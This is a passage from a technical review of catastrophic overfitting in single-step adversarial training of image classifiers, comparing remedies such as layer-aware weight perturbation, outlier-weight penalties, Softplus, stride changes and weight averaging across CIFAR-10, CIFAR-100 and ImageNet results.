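Lin and colleagues' layer-by-layer study offers some of the evidence from deep networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find. They trained a PreActResNet-18 using random-start FGSM at ε = 16/255, where this training reliably collapses. They tested each layer's sensitivity to random changes in its weights and computed the singular values of the convolution kernels. A singular value is the factor by which a layer stretches an input in a particular direction. Before the collapse, the singular values within each layer were fairly similar. Afterwards they were more spread out, and the largest ones in the early layers had nearly tripled.

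This resembles the growth of the Laplace filter in the four-filter network, but growth during a collapse doesn't prove that the large weights caused it. Lin and colleagues therefore removed weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network, which started with 26% accuracy under FGSM and almost none under PGD:

- Removing the smallest weights made almost no difference under either attack.
- Removing random weights in growing numbers cut FGSM accuracy to 6% and slightly raised PGD accuracy.
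- Removing the largest 10% cut FGSM accuracy by 22 points and raised PGD accuracy to 2.65%. PGD accuracy rose further as they removed more.

Removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had much less effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that the collapsed network depends on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", features that are tied to large weights in the early layers and defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust.

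The evidence for the first half of this claim is strong, since a small share of the early weights accounted for most of the resistance to FGSM. The evidence that the shortcuts also block real robustness is weaker, because an accuracy of 2.65% is below the 10% that random guessing would achieve. However, a network that loses weights without retraining is unlikely to recover fully.

### Layer-aware weight perturbation

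Lin and colleagues' remedy disturbs the weights during training, most strongly in the first layer, so that the network cannot come to depend on a few of them. They call it Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP). For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the pixels and the weights. One backward pass provides both.
2. Build the image perturbation δ from the pixel gradient, as in FGSM.
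3. Move each layer's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. The distance is a fraction λₗ of the size of the weights.
4. Compute the loss on x + δ with the changed weights, and make the usual update from there.

The fraction for layer l in a network of L layers is

λₗ = β · [ 1 − ( ln l / ln(L + 1) )^γ ]

For the first layer, ln l = 0, so the fraction is β. With 17 layers and γ = 0.3, the value Lin and colleagues used, the fraction is 35% of β for the second layer, 16% for the fifth and less than 1% for the last.

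LAP can be added to any single-step method. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 84.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain FGSM with LAP | 79.1% | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.1% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM with LAP | 83.8% | 43.1% | 26.0% |
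| N-FGSM | 80.4% | 44.2% | 30.3% |
| N-FGSM with LAP | 80.8% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
| GradAlign | 82.4% | 44.8% | 29.9% |
| PGD-10 | 80.9% | 46.4% | 33.1% |

LAP prevented every collapse, both in the table and at larger budgets. Where the original method was already stable, LAP added less than one point. N-FGSM without LAP was more robust than the other two single-step methods with it, so N-FGSM's strong noise contributes more to the best result than LAP's weight perturbation.

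An epoch with LAP took 11.8 seconds, only 7% longer than plain FGSM, while PGD-10 took 59.1 seconds. But LAP's strength β needs tuning. At 8/255, Lin and colleagues used 0.03 for plain FGSM, 0.002 for random-start FGSM and 0.001 for N-FGSM.

LAP does not solve robust overfitting. Plain FGSM with LAP did not collapse in 200-epoch runs at 8/255, but it finished with 31.3% accuracy under PGD-50-10. After 30 epochs it had reached 41.2% under AutoAttack, a harder test.

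Lin and colleagues also varied the method at 16/255. An earlier form of weight perturbation, which treats all layers alike and does not carry the perturbations over from one batch to the next, failed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Carrying them over prevented it, but clean accuracy fell to 30.0%, compared with 64.8% for LAP. Perturbing only the first layer did not prevent it.

This last result seems to conflict with the success of the first-layer penalty. The size of the budget can't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues' penalty also prevented the collapse at 16/255. A more likely reason is that the penalty directly limits how strongly the first layer's filters respond to δ. LAP exposes the network to small changes in the weights so that it learns to tolerate them, but it doesn't directly limit that response.

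### Penalizing outlier weights

The ordinary training loss does little to prevent these changes in the weights. Pan followed straight lines in weight space from a running average of the weights to the weights of a network that had collapsed under plain FGSM. Along these lines, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. A penalty on the weights can limit these changes, but it has to target the right weights.

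A recent comparison comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They found that collapsed ResNet-18 networks contain outliers, weights far from the average size in their layer. Their penalty covers all the convolutional layers and adds the following amount for each weight w:

exp( |w − w̄| / (w̄ + α) − 10 ) · |w − w̄|

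Here w̄ is the average absolute weight in the layer, and α is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential concentrates the penalty on weights far above this average. For a positive weight, the exponential factor is about 0.0001 at twice the average, 1 at 11 times the average, and 7.4 at 13 times.

Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. Random-start FGSM collapsed in all three runs without the penalty and in none with it. With the penalty, the final networks had 74.8% clean accuracy and 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Lin and colleagues' random-start FGSM with LAP was equally robust at this budget. GradAlign collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable at 16/255, so its success may depend on the training schedule or the choice of λ.

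Simpler ways of limiting the weights did not work as well. With an ordinary L2 penalty, which shrinks all the weights, the network still lost its robustness late in training. Clipping the outliers helped, but training was unstable and could collapse again at any point. Li and colleagues' plain FGSM run also collapsed, even though it used weight decay, which has much the same effect as an L2 penalty.

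Shrinking the network's weights in general is therefore unlikely to explain why the first-layer penalty works. The penalty might still work because it shrinks the first layer much more strongly than weight decay does. Replacing ‖ω₁δ‖₁ with an equally strong penalty on ‖ω₁‖₁, which ignores the perturbation, would test this. If training stayed stable, shrinking the first layer's weights would be enough. If it collapsed, the penalty's effect would depend on the filters' response to δ.

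## Combined changes, larger networks and larger perturbations

Li and colleagues developed their changes one at a time on a PreActResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255. They then combined several of them, and tested each change on a wider network, at twice the perturbation size and on CIFAR-100. A change counts as preventing catastrophic overfitting if robust accuracy stays well above zero until the end of training. Most of the changes that meet this criterion still produce models less robust than those from multi-step training.

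### Combinations on the base network

Li and colleagues tested five combinations, and none collapsed:

| Changes | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking + first-layer penalty | 81.7% | 46.9% | 42.8% |
| Masking + stride 2 | 82.4% | 47.3% | 44.4% |
| Masking + Softplus | 81.1% | 49.7% | 46.1% |
| Stride 2 + Softplus + first-layer penalty | 81.2% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Stride 2 + Softplus | 82.1% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
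| PGD-10 training, no changes | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% |

The three combinations with Softplus are clearly the most robust, although Softplus alone was one of the weaker changes. Adding masking or stride 2 to Softplus raises clean accuracy by 6 to 7 points and AutoAttack accuracy by about 3. The gain in clean accuracy from masking is odd, because masking lowered it when Li and colleagues compared masking with a random start. Perhaps Softplus alone left training slightly unstable and the second change corrected this. But robust accuracy was steadiest at small values of α, and they used α = 2, so this explanation is uncertain.

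Masking doesn't improve stride 2, which reaches 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with or without it. It doesn't help the first-layer penalty either, but the evidence for this is weak. All three accuracies with masking and the penalty match those of the penalty alone to one decimal place, and separately trained networks rarely agree so closely. Li and colleagues conclude that masking prevents the collapse but doesn't make a stable network more robust.

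Stride 2 with Softplus comes within 1.8 points of multi-step training under AutoAttack, compared with 3.8 for stride 2 alone. It beats masking with Softplus by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Adding the first-layer penalty as a third change brings no benefit. Li and colleagues did not report results for the penalty paired with only Softplus or only stride 2.

The 1.8-point gap is also between two different networks, because the multi-step reference uses ReLU and a stride of 1. Softplus slightly improved multi-step training in Pang and colleagues' experiments, so the gap might be wider if both methods were used on the same network.

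### A wider network

WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, ten times the usual number of channels and about four times as many weights as PreActResNet-18. On this network, random-start FGSM collapsed completely, with 89.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The table compares AutoAttack accuracy on the two networks:

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 41.0% | 0.0% | −41.0 |
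| Fixed masks | 43.0% | 21.0% | −22.0 |
| Masking | 44.2% | 31.6% | −12.6 |
| Softplus | 43.0% | 44.1% | +1.1 |
| First-layer penalty | 42.8% | 44.8% | +2.0 |
| Stride 2 | 44.4% | 46.0% | +1.6 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 42.7% | 46.1% | +3.4 |
| GradAlign | 44.0% | 46.8% | +2.8 |
| Stride 2 + Softplus | 46.4% | 47.3% | +0.9 |
| PGD-10 | 48.2% | 52.2% | +4.0 |

Li and colleagues count all of their changes as successes here because none ended with zero robustness. This includes fixed masks, which reached 21.0% robustness, less than half that of multi-step training. Both versions of masking needed a ratio of 70% to keep training stable, so the attacks used less than a third of each image.

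With the larger network, the best combination still leads the other single-step methods, but it trails multi-step training by 4.9 points, up from 1.8. Multi-step training gains 4.0 points from the larger network, while the combination gains only 0.9.

This lag varies among single-step methods. Under PGD-50-10, GradAlign trailed multi-step training by 4.3 points on the small network and 4.0 on the wide one, and the gradient-norm penalty trailed by 6.0 on both. Stride 2, Softplus and the first-layer penalty each trailed by about 5 points on the small network and more than 8 on the wide one. GradAlign and the gradient-norm penalty, whose gaps didn't grow, both penalize input gradients directly, which also makes them the slowest methods. These comparisons rest on single results without margins of error, but the other three methods all fell behind by a similar amount.

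De Jorge and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, a slightly shallower network, for 30 epochs with three seeds. Under the PGD-50-10 attack, N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds strong noise and doesn't clip, was about 3 points less robust than PGD-10 training. The gap was the same on a PreActResNet-18, so a wider network doesn't have to increase the robustness gap between single-step and multi-step training.

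Other methods besides masking also need new settings on a wide network. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues had to double N-FGSM's noise range to 4ε. GradAlign failed at its usual strength on CIFAR-100 at budgets from 6/255 to 12/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they found no competitive GradAlign setting at 6/255 or above, and some networks produced almost the same output for every image.

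### How the collapse depends on the budget

Single-step training works well at small budgets without any special measures. De Jorge and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at eight budgets and attacked each with PGD-50-10 at the budget used in training. These are the averages over three seeds at six of them:

| ε | Plain FGSM | Random-start FGSM | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
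| 2/255 | 79.4% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| 4/255 | 67.1% | 66.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| 6/255 | 56.3% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.4% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.7% | 32.2% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, plain FGSM training is as robust as PGD-10 training. At 6/255 it is 2.5 points behind, and at 8/255 it collapses. N-FGSM, also a single-step method, never collapses in these runs, but its gap to PGD-10 grows steadily, from almost nothing at 2/255 to 3.2 points at 8/255 and about 4.5 at 16/255.

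The linear approximation behind FGSM helps to explain why the budget matters. With s as the sign of the gradient and H as the matrix of second derivatives, the curvature term that FGSM ignores, divided by the rise in the loss that it predicts, is

ε · sᵀHs / (2‖∇ₓL‖₁)

Doubling the budget doubles this relative error unless training halves the curvature relative to the slope. A fix that is strong enough at 8/255 may therefore be too weak at 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised GradAlign's strength λ from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255.

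With more attack steps, catastrophic overfitting starts at larger perturbations, but it still occurs. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, training with a two-step PGD attack was stable for perturbations up to 12/255. At 16/255, robust accuracy averaged 9.6% with a standard deviation of 13.4 points, which means some runs collapsed and others did not.

The budget at which training fails also depends on the data and the network. In the next table, the number before each arrow is the largest budget at which all of de Jorge and colleagues' runs stayed stable. The number after the arrow is the next budget they tested, at which at least some runs collapsed. All values are in units of 1/255.

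| Dataset | Network | Plain FGSM | Random-start FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 8 → 10 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 6 → 8 | 8 → 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 4 → 6 | 6 → 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 4 → 6 | 6 → 8 |
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 6 |

VGG-16 is an older convolutional network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. Trained with plain FGSM, it reached 44.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, the perturbation size at which the PreActResNet-18 collapsed. The wider network fails earlier than the PreActResNet-18, which is consistent with the collapse of random-start FGSM in Li and colleagues' test.

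Near the limit, small differences in the set-up can decide the outcome. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, report both 0% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and 35.8% under AutoAttack for random-start FGSM on WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so the two figures are very unlikely to come from the same networks.

Mehouachi and Jabari also found that training stayed stable when they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 32/255 instead of limiting the change to each pixel. But this budget is very small. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, it allows a change of about 0.6/255 each. De Jorge and colleagues saw FGSM training collapse under a Euclidean limit, though mostly at budgets well above those researchers usually test.

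### The changes at ε = 16/255

Doubling the budget changes the order of Li and colleagues' methods considerably:

| Training at ε = 16/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| Stride 2 | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed masks | 50.1% | 19.1% |
| Masking | 51.6% | 20.4% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 58.6% | 25.1% |
| First-layer penalty | 59.3% | 25.1% |
| Softplus | 35.2% | 25.2% |

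Stride 2, the most robust of the low-compute single changes on the wide network, collapses completely. The first-layer penalty and Softplus are equally robust, but the Softplus network misclassifies nearly two thirds of clean images, so the first-layer penalty is the better choice. It also matches the gradient-norm penalty in less than half the training time.

Robust accuracy alone can be misleading because trainers can often trade clean accuracy for robustness. For N-FGSM tested at 8/255, De Jorge and colleagues found that training at 12/255 instead of 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 48.1% to 50.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.6% to 71.5%. Softplus at 16/255 has much lower clean accuracy than the first-layer penalty and no higher robust accuracy.

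Li and colleagues give no multi-step result at this budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 training reached 30.65% with early stopping and 33.24% without it. The second figure is the better comparison because Li and colleagues also evaluated their models at the end of training, though they trained for 110 epochs instead of 30.

In *Supplementary Material for “Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence”*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 110 epochs and cut the learning rate at the same points as Li and colleagues, which makes their results a closer match. Their multi-step training finished with 65.3% clean accuracy and 33.8% accuracy under PGD-50, averaged over three runs. At 16/255, models trained with the first-layer penalty are therefore about 8 or 9 points less robust than multi-step models and retain about three quarters of their robustness. At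 8/255, the gap was 5.0 points and they retained nine tenths.

Staying stable for 110 epochs at this budget is still an achievement. GradAlign finished at 0.0% in Zhao and colleagues' runs, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reached 28.9% with it in 30 epochs. The longer schedule is a likely reason, because De Jorge and colleagues found that the usual λ of 0.2 failed to prevent collapse in long training even at 8/255 and had to raise it to 0.632.

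Li and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results at 16/255, where PGD can overestimate robustness. For example, one of Zhao and colleagues' single-step methods limits how much the loss can change from the previous epoch. It scored 32.6% under PGD-50, close to the 33.8% of multi-step training, but only 15.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.9% for multi-step training.

Even methods without such a large discrepancy lose about 8 points of accuracy at this budget when AutoAttack replaces PGD. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests, N-FGSM's accuracy fell from 27.7% to 19.0% and GradAlign's from 26.6% to 18.4%. If the first-layer penalty lost as much, its AutoAttack accuracy would be about 17%.

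The tests at 16/255 did not include stride 2 with Softplus, the best combination at 8/255. Testing it would show whether Softplus can stabilize the stride-2 network at the larger perturbation size, and whether stride 2 can recover the clean accuracy that Softplus loses.

### CIFAR-100

Each class in CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images as a class in CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM collapsed on it at 8/255, and all of Li and colleagues' changes prevented this:

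| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 51.6% | 22.3% |
| Fixed masks | 52.3% | 22.4% |
| First-layer penalty | 52.8% | 23.1% |
| Stride 2 | 57.9% | 25.2% |
| Masking | 56.4% | 25.3% |
| Softplus | 51.6% | 25.7% |

The three most robust methods are within half a point of each other, but stride 2 and masking classify considerably more clean images correctly than Softplus. The first-layer penalty, which did best at 16/255, is less robust than all three here, so none of the changes is best in every test.

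With the same type of network and attack on CIFAR-100, de Jorge and colleagues reached 28.6% robust accuracy with multi-step PGD-10 training and 26.5% with N-FGSM. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 54.8% and 54.9%. Li and colleagues' changes were about 3 to 6 points less robust than PGD-10 training, but the comparison is only approximate because de Jorge and colleagues trained for 30 epochs. Li and colleagues did not report multi-step or AutoAttack results for CIFAR-100, and they did not test combinations of changes on it.

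### ImageNet

Li and colleagues ran no tests on ImageNet. The closest evidence on ImageNet comes from Peng and colleagues, whose network with a 3×3 kernel at stride 2 collapsed, and from Xie and colleagues, who got gains from smooth activation functions in training that was already stable.

Other experiments show when plain FGSM fails on this dataset. Mehouachi and Jabari compare four single-step methods on a ResNet-50, taking the first three rows from de Jorge and colleagues and adding their own method, lᵖ-FGSM. The figures are accuracies under PGD-50-10:

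| Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| Random-start FGSM | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| lᵖ-FGSM | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

Plain FGSM is as good as the alternatives at 2/255 but collapses at 6/255. Its clean accuracy is almost the same at 4/255 and 6/255 (48.50% and 48.55%), so measuring clean accuracy would not reveal the collapse.

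Andriushchenko and Flammarion got the opposite result at 6/255. Their plain FGSM run remained stable and reached 20.6%, while random-start FGSM lost its robustness after three epochs and ended at 0.1%. They did not repeat the runs with other seeds because of the computation required. They also increased the image resolution during training, while de Jorge and colleagues left out the resizing. Both groups found plain FGSM stable at 2/255 and 4/255, so 6/255 is probably close to the limit, where either method can fail.

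The method that Mehouachi and Jabari added replaces FGSM's equal steps with

δ = ε · sign(g) · ( |g| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1)

Here g is the input gradient, and the formula applies to each entry separately. The norm ‖g‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the entries' absolute values. At q = 1 the last factor equals 1, so the formula gives plain FGSM. For larger q, pixels with small slopes move less. At q = 1.1, for example, a pixel whose slope is a hundredth of another's moves 63% as far. ZeroGrad leaves such pixels out of the attack step. Mehouachi and Jabari choose q separately for each image and increase it when a few pixels dominate the gradient.

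Their method has the highest accuracy in the table at 4/255 and 6/255, but the comparison may not be fair. They fine-tuned a pretrained network and state that the other methods also started from pretrained weights, but de Jorge and colleagues mention no pretraining for their own runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain FGSM runs were more robust than lᵖ-FGSM at all three budgets, with 42.1%, 30.6% and 20.6%. Differences in the training set-up therefore matter at least as much as differences between the methods. None of these experiments includes multi-step training, so they show where the collapse occurs but not how much less robust the single-step methods are than multi-step training.

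With much larger perturbations, networks may learn very little. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 16/255, and none of their three single-step methods reached 2% accuracy under PGD-50. The random-start network classified only 4.8% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy was 2.5% under both FGSM and PGD-10. A collapsed network would have been much more accurate under FGSM than under PGD-10, so the low accuracy came from poor learning rather than collapse.

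## Why such different changes prevent the collapse

Masking changes the images, a larger stride and a smooth activation function change the network, and the first-layer penalty changes the loss. All four prevent or greatly reduce catastrophic overfitting at ε = 8/255. Either they remove the same cause in different ways, or the collapse needs several conditions and each change removes one of them. Li and colleagues did not test which of these is true. Other researchers have proposed several explanations of the collapse, which lead to different expectations about the four changes.

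One explanation is that FGSM's perturbation reaches beyond the region where the loss is close to linear. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with FGSM and found that late in training the average loss was much higher under PGD than under FGSM. With PGD training, the two losses stayed close. N-FGSM avoids the collapse despite its long perturbations, so the curvature of the loss must matter as well as the perturbation's length. This doesn't explain why the loss becomes more curved during training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the collapse to an imbalance between the inner and outer optimization, which is a more general description of the same problem.

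### Self-fitting

After a collapse, FGSM perturbations no longer reduce the network's accuracy. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that these perturbations contain information that helps the network classify the image, whereas earlier studies mostly concluded that they had become meaningless. FGSM computes the perturbation from the image, the network's weights and the correct label, so the perturbation can contain information about the label. A network that learns to detect this information can lower its training loss without becoming robust, which He and colleagues call self-fitting.

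They tested it by giving each image a random label and computing the FGSM perturbation for that label:

x_random = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_random))

The step raises the loss for the random label, so it should push the network's prediction away from that label. In a normal network with ten classes, the prediction should match the random label less than 10% of the time. In a collapsed ResNet-18, it matched up to about 40% of the time at 8/255 and more than 90% at 16/255. The match rate increased as training continued after the collapse.

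He and colleagues also varied the size of the step for a single image. Small steps made the network less confident in the label used to compute the perturbation, which is the purpose of FGSM, but steps close to ε made it more confident. This agrees with the vulnerable intervals that Kim and colleagues found between clean images and their FGSM examples.

The random-label test is direct evidence that the perturbation encodes the label. This signal almost completely overrides the image at 16/255, but it usually doesn't at 8/255, the perturbation size Li and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

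He and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that detects the signal. They measured how much each output channel of the first layer varied across the training images. After the collapse, a few channels varied much more than before, while many hardly varied at all. Removing the single most variable channel had these effects at 8/255:

| Network | FGSM accuracy | FGSM accuracy without the channel |
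|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, before collapse | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-18, after collapse | 99.3% | 13.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, before collapse | 51.2% | 31.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, after collapse | 99.5% | 7.1% |

Removing the channel changed the collapsed ResNet-18's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the channel served almost entirely to recognize FGSM examples. The wide network's first layer has only 16 channels, while the ResNet-18's has 64, which may be why removing one channel also hurt the wide network before the collapse.

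When He and colleagues removed the channel and resumed training, the ResNet-18 quickly regained robustness against PGD, and the next collapse came later. This is stronger evidence than Lin and colleagues' pruning experiments, in which PGD accuracy stayed very low because they did not retrain the network. But He and colleagues trained without weight decay to make the collapse easier to reproduce, which may have let one channel dominate more than it would in Li and colleagues' set-up.

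Stronger attacks don't always prevent self-fitting. At a budget of 16/255, training still collapsed when He and colleagues ran seven PGD steps before the FGSM step. Multi-step training also collapsed at this budget when each step was 12/255 or larger, and adding more steps did not help.

### The comparison with backdoors

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives them a chosen label. The trained network assigns any image with the trigger to that class. "Unlearnable" data is similar, but every training image gets a perturbation and keeps its correct label. The network learns to classify the perturbations and fails on clean images. Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of this failure, in which the FGSM perturbations act as triggers during training.

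Their account adds a specific claim to self-fitting: the perturbations for different images of the same class share a common pattern. To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a loss term that rewards new perturbations for differing from it:

L_aux = −α ‖ δ_sign − δ_average ‖₂

With this term, random-start FGSM no longer collapsed at 16/255. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 finished with 21.0% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 0.0% without the term. The term also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a PreActResNet-18.

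This doesn't prove that shared patterns cause the collapse, because many other penalties prevent it too. The sign function's derivative is also zero almost everywhere, so the term can only affect the weights if the code uses a substitute derivative. That substitute might stabilize training for some other reason.

Two other measurements by Zhao and colleagues suggest that any shared pattern is weak. In a healthy network, perturbations for different classes were clearly separate, but after a collapse their distributions overlapped. Perturbations within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. Zhao and colleagues accept that the shared component is only a small part of the perturbation.

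A better test of the analogy is whether a remedy for one problem also works on the other. Zhao and colleagues applied their penalty on outlier weights to ordinary training on unlearnable data:

| Size of the planted perturbations | Clean accuracy without the penalty | With the penalty | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.5% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| 6/255 | 10.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
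| 8/255 | 9.9% | 46.6% | 86.3% |

The success at 4/255 and 6/255 suggests that both problems involve a few unusually large weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger perturbation is easier to associate with a label, so the network can make the association without such weights.

They also applied a standard backdoor defence, training collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch. This restored stable training, but the collapse tended to return. Training on clean images can weaken the network's dependence on the perturbations, but it doesn't change the attack that created that dependence.

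### Gradients concentrated in a few pixels

Mehouachi and Jabari propose that the collapse occurs when a few pixels dominate the gradient but FGSM still moves every pixel by the full ε. They measure this concentration with the participation ratio, adapted from a quantity that physicists use to describe how widely an electron is spread:

PR₁(g) = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries and ‖g‖₂ is its Euclidean length. The ratio ranges from 1, when a single pixel has all the gradient, to the number of pixel values d, when all the slopes are equally large. It also gives the angle θ between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation, through cos θ = √(PR₁/d). For an image with four pixel values:

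| Gradient | ‖g‖₁ | ‖g‖₂² | PR₁ | Angle θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0° |
| (7, −1, 1, −1) | 10 | 52 | 1.9 | 46° |
| (100, −1, 1, −1) | 103 | 10,003 | 1.06 | 59° |

FGSM computes the same perturbation, (ε, −ε, ε, −ε), in all three cases. With the second gradient, the first pixel accounts for 70% of the predicted rise in the loss. Leaving the other three pixels unchanged would halve the perturbation's length but reduce the predicted rise by only 30%.

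Their attack, lᵖ-FGSM, uses this angle to choose the exponent q, which sets how much less the pixels with small slopes move:

q = 1 + ( τ · √(d/PR₁) − 1 ) / ΔH, with τ = cos( (1 − β)θ )

The setting β is the fraction by which the attack should reduce the angle. The entropy gap ΔH measures how unevenly the gradient is spread. It equals the unweighted average of −log ρᵢ minus the entropy −Σρᵢ log ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is each absolute slope divided by the sum of all the absolute slopes.

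For the gradient (7, −1, 1, −1), the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and ΔH is 1.82 − 0.94 = 0.88. With β = 0.1, the target angle is 41.5° and q is 1.09. The first pixel then moves by 0.97ε and the others by 0.82ε.

Mehouachi and Jabari found that the participation ratio dropped sharply when a WideResNet-28-10 collapsed. The concentration of the gradient could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause, and they describe the link as preliminary.

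They also compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 in a more controlled way, using the same noisy start and the same additional loss term for both. Training collapsed in one of three runs with the FGSM step and in none with their step, a difference that could easily be chance. On CIFAR-100, their method without these additions collapsed late in training at β = 0.04.

The method may also work because it shortens the perturbation. The attack keeps the perturbation's p-norm at ε, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so its Euclidean length is at most d^(−1/p) times that of FGSM. This effect is barely visible in the four-pixel example but is larger for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, β settings from 0.01 to 0.04 would shorten the perturbation to between 0.94 and 0.80 of the FGSM length. Random-start FGSM with the recommended step shortens it to 0.89.

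Their experiments with a fixed p also fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, the highest stable p was between about 16 and 32. At ε = 8/255, these values limit the root-mean-square change per pixel to 4.8/255 and 6.2/255. De Jorge and colleagues found almost the same limit for plain FGSM on this network: training was stable at 4/255 and collapsed at 6/255. The adaptive attack might therefore work mainly by shortening the perturbation. Comparing it with plain FGSM scaled to the same length for each image would test this.

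### Weight drift

To study how the weights change during a collapse, Pan kept a running average of them in the plain FGSM runs. After each batch, the new average was 99.95% of the previous average plus 0.05% of the current weights. Pan saved the current and averaged weights every 100 batches, about four times per epoch, and compared them as the network collapsed.

Over the 100 batches in which the collapse occurred, the two versions behaved very differently:

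| Measurement | Training weights before | Training weights after | Averaged weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | not given |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Before testing the averaged weights, Pan used 4,096 training images to recalculate the statistics in the network's normalization layers. Without this step, the averaged network performed no better than random guessing.

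More frequent measurements showed a brief warning before the collapse. The cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy then collapsed within about 75 batches. Images that the network classified by a narrow margin tended to lose their robustness first. Images lost robustness in a similar order in a second run, so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

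To find out why training did not reverse the change, Pan tested points on a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the training weights w:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

Pan recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The 69–77% drop in PGD-10 accuracy came mostly beyond α = 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end. Gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss, so it does little to move the weights back. Pan calls such directions "blind".

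The loss may be more sensitive to the collapse than these percentages suggest. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which sets the target for the correct class to 64% and for each other class to 4%. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it cannot fall below 1.44, while giving all ten classes equal probability gives a loss of 2.30. A change of 7.5% from a loss of 2.0 would then cover about a sixth of the range between those two values. The loss still changes much less than robustness does.

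The averaged weights probably stayed robust because they lag behind the training weights. Weights from the last 100 batches make up only 5% of the average, and those from the last full epoch make up 17%. If the training weights jumped once and then stayed there, the average would take about five to eight epochs to move 60–80% of the way to them. In 4 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark, the average also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs after the training weights. In the other seven, it stayed robust until training ended.

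Pan gives a different reason, that averaging the weights cancels out random drift. The argument requires the displacement to stay statistically stable and also to keep growing as training continues, but it can't do both. If the weights drift as a random walk, their average drifts too, only more slowly.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy replaces the training weights with their average when robustness drops. At the end of each epoch, the trainer does the following:

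1. Measure PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images.
2. Compare it with the best value so far.
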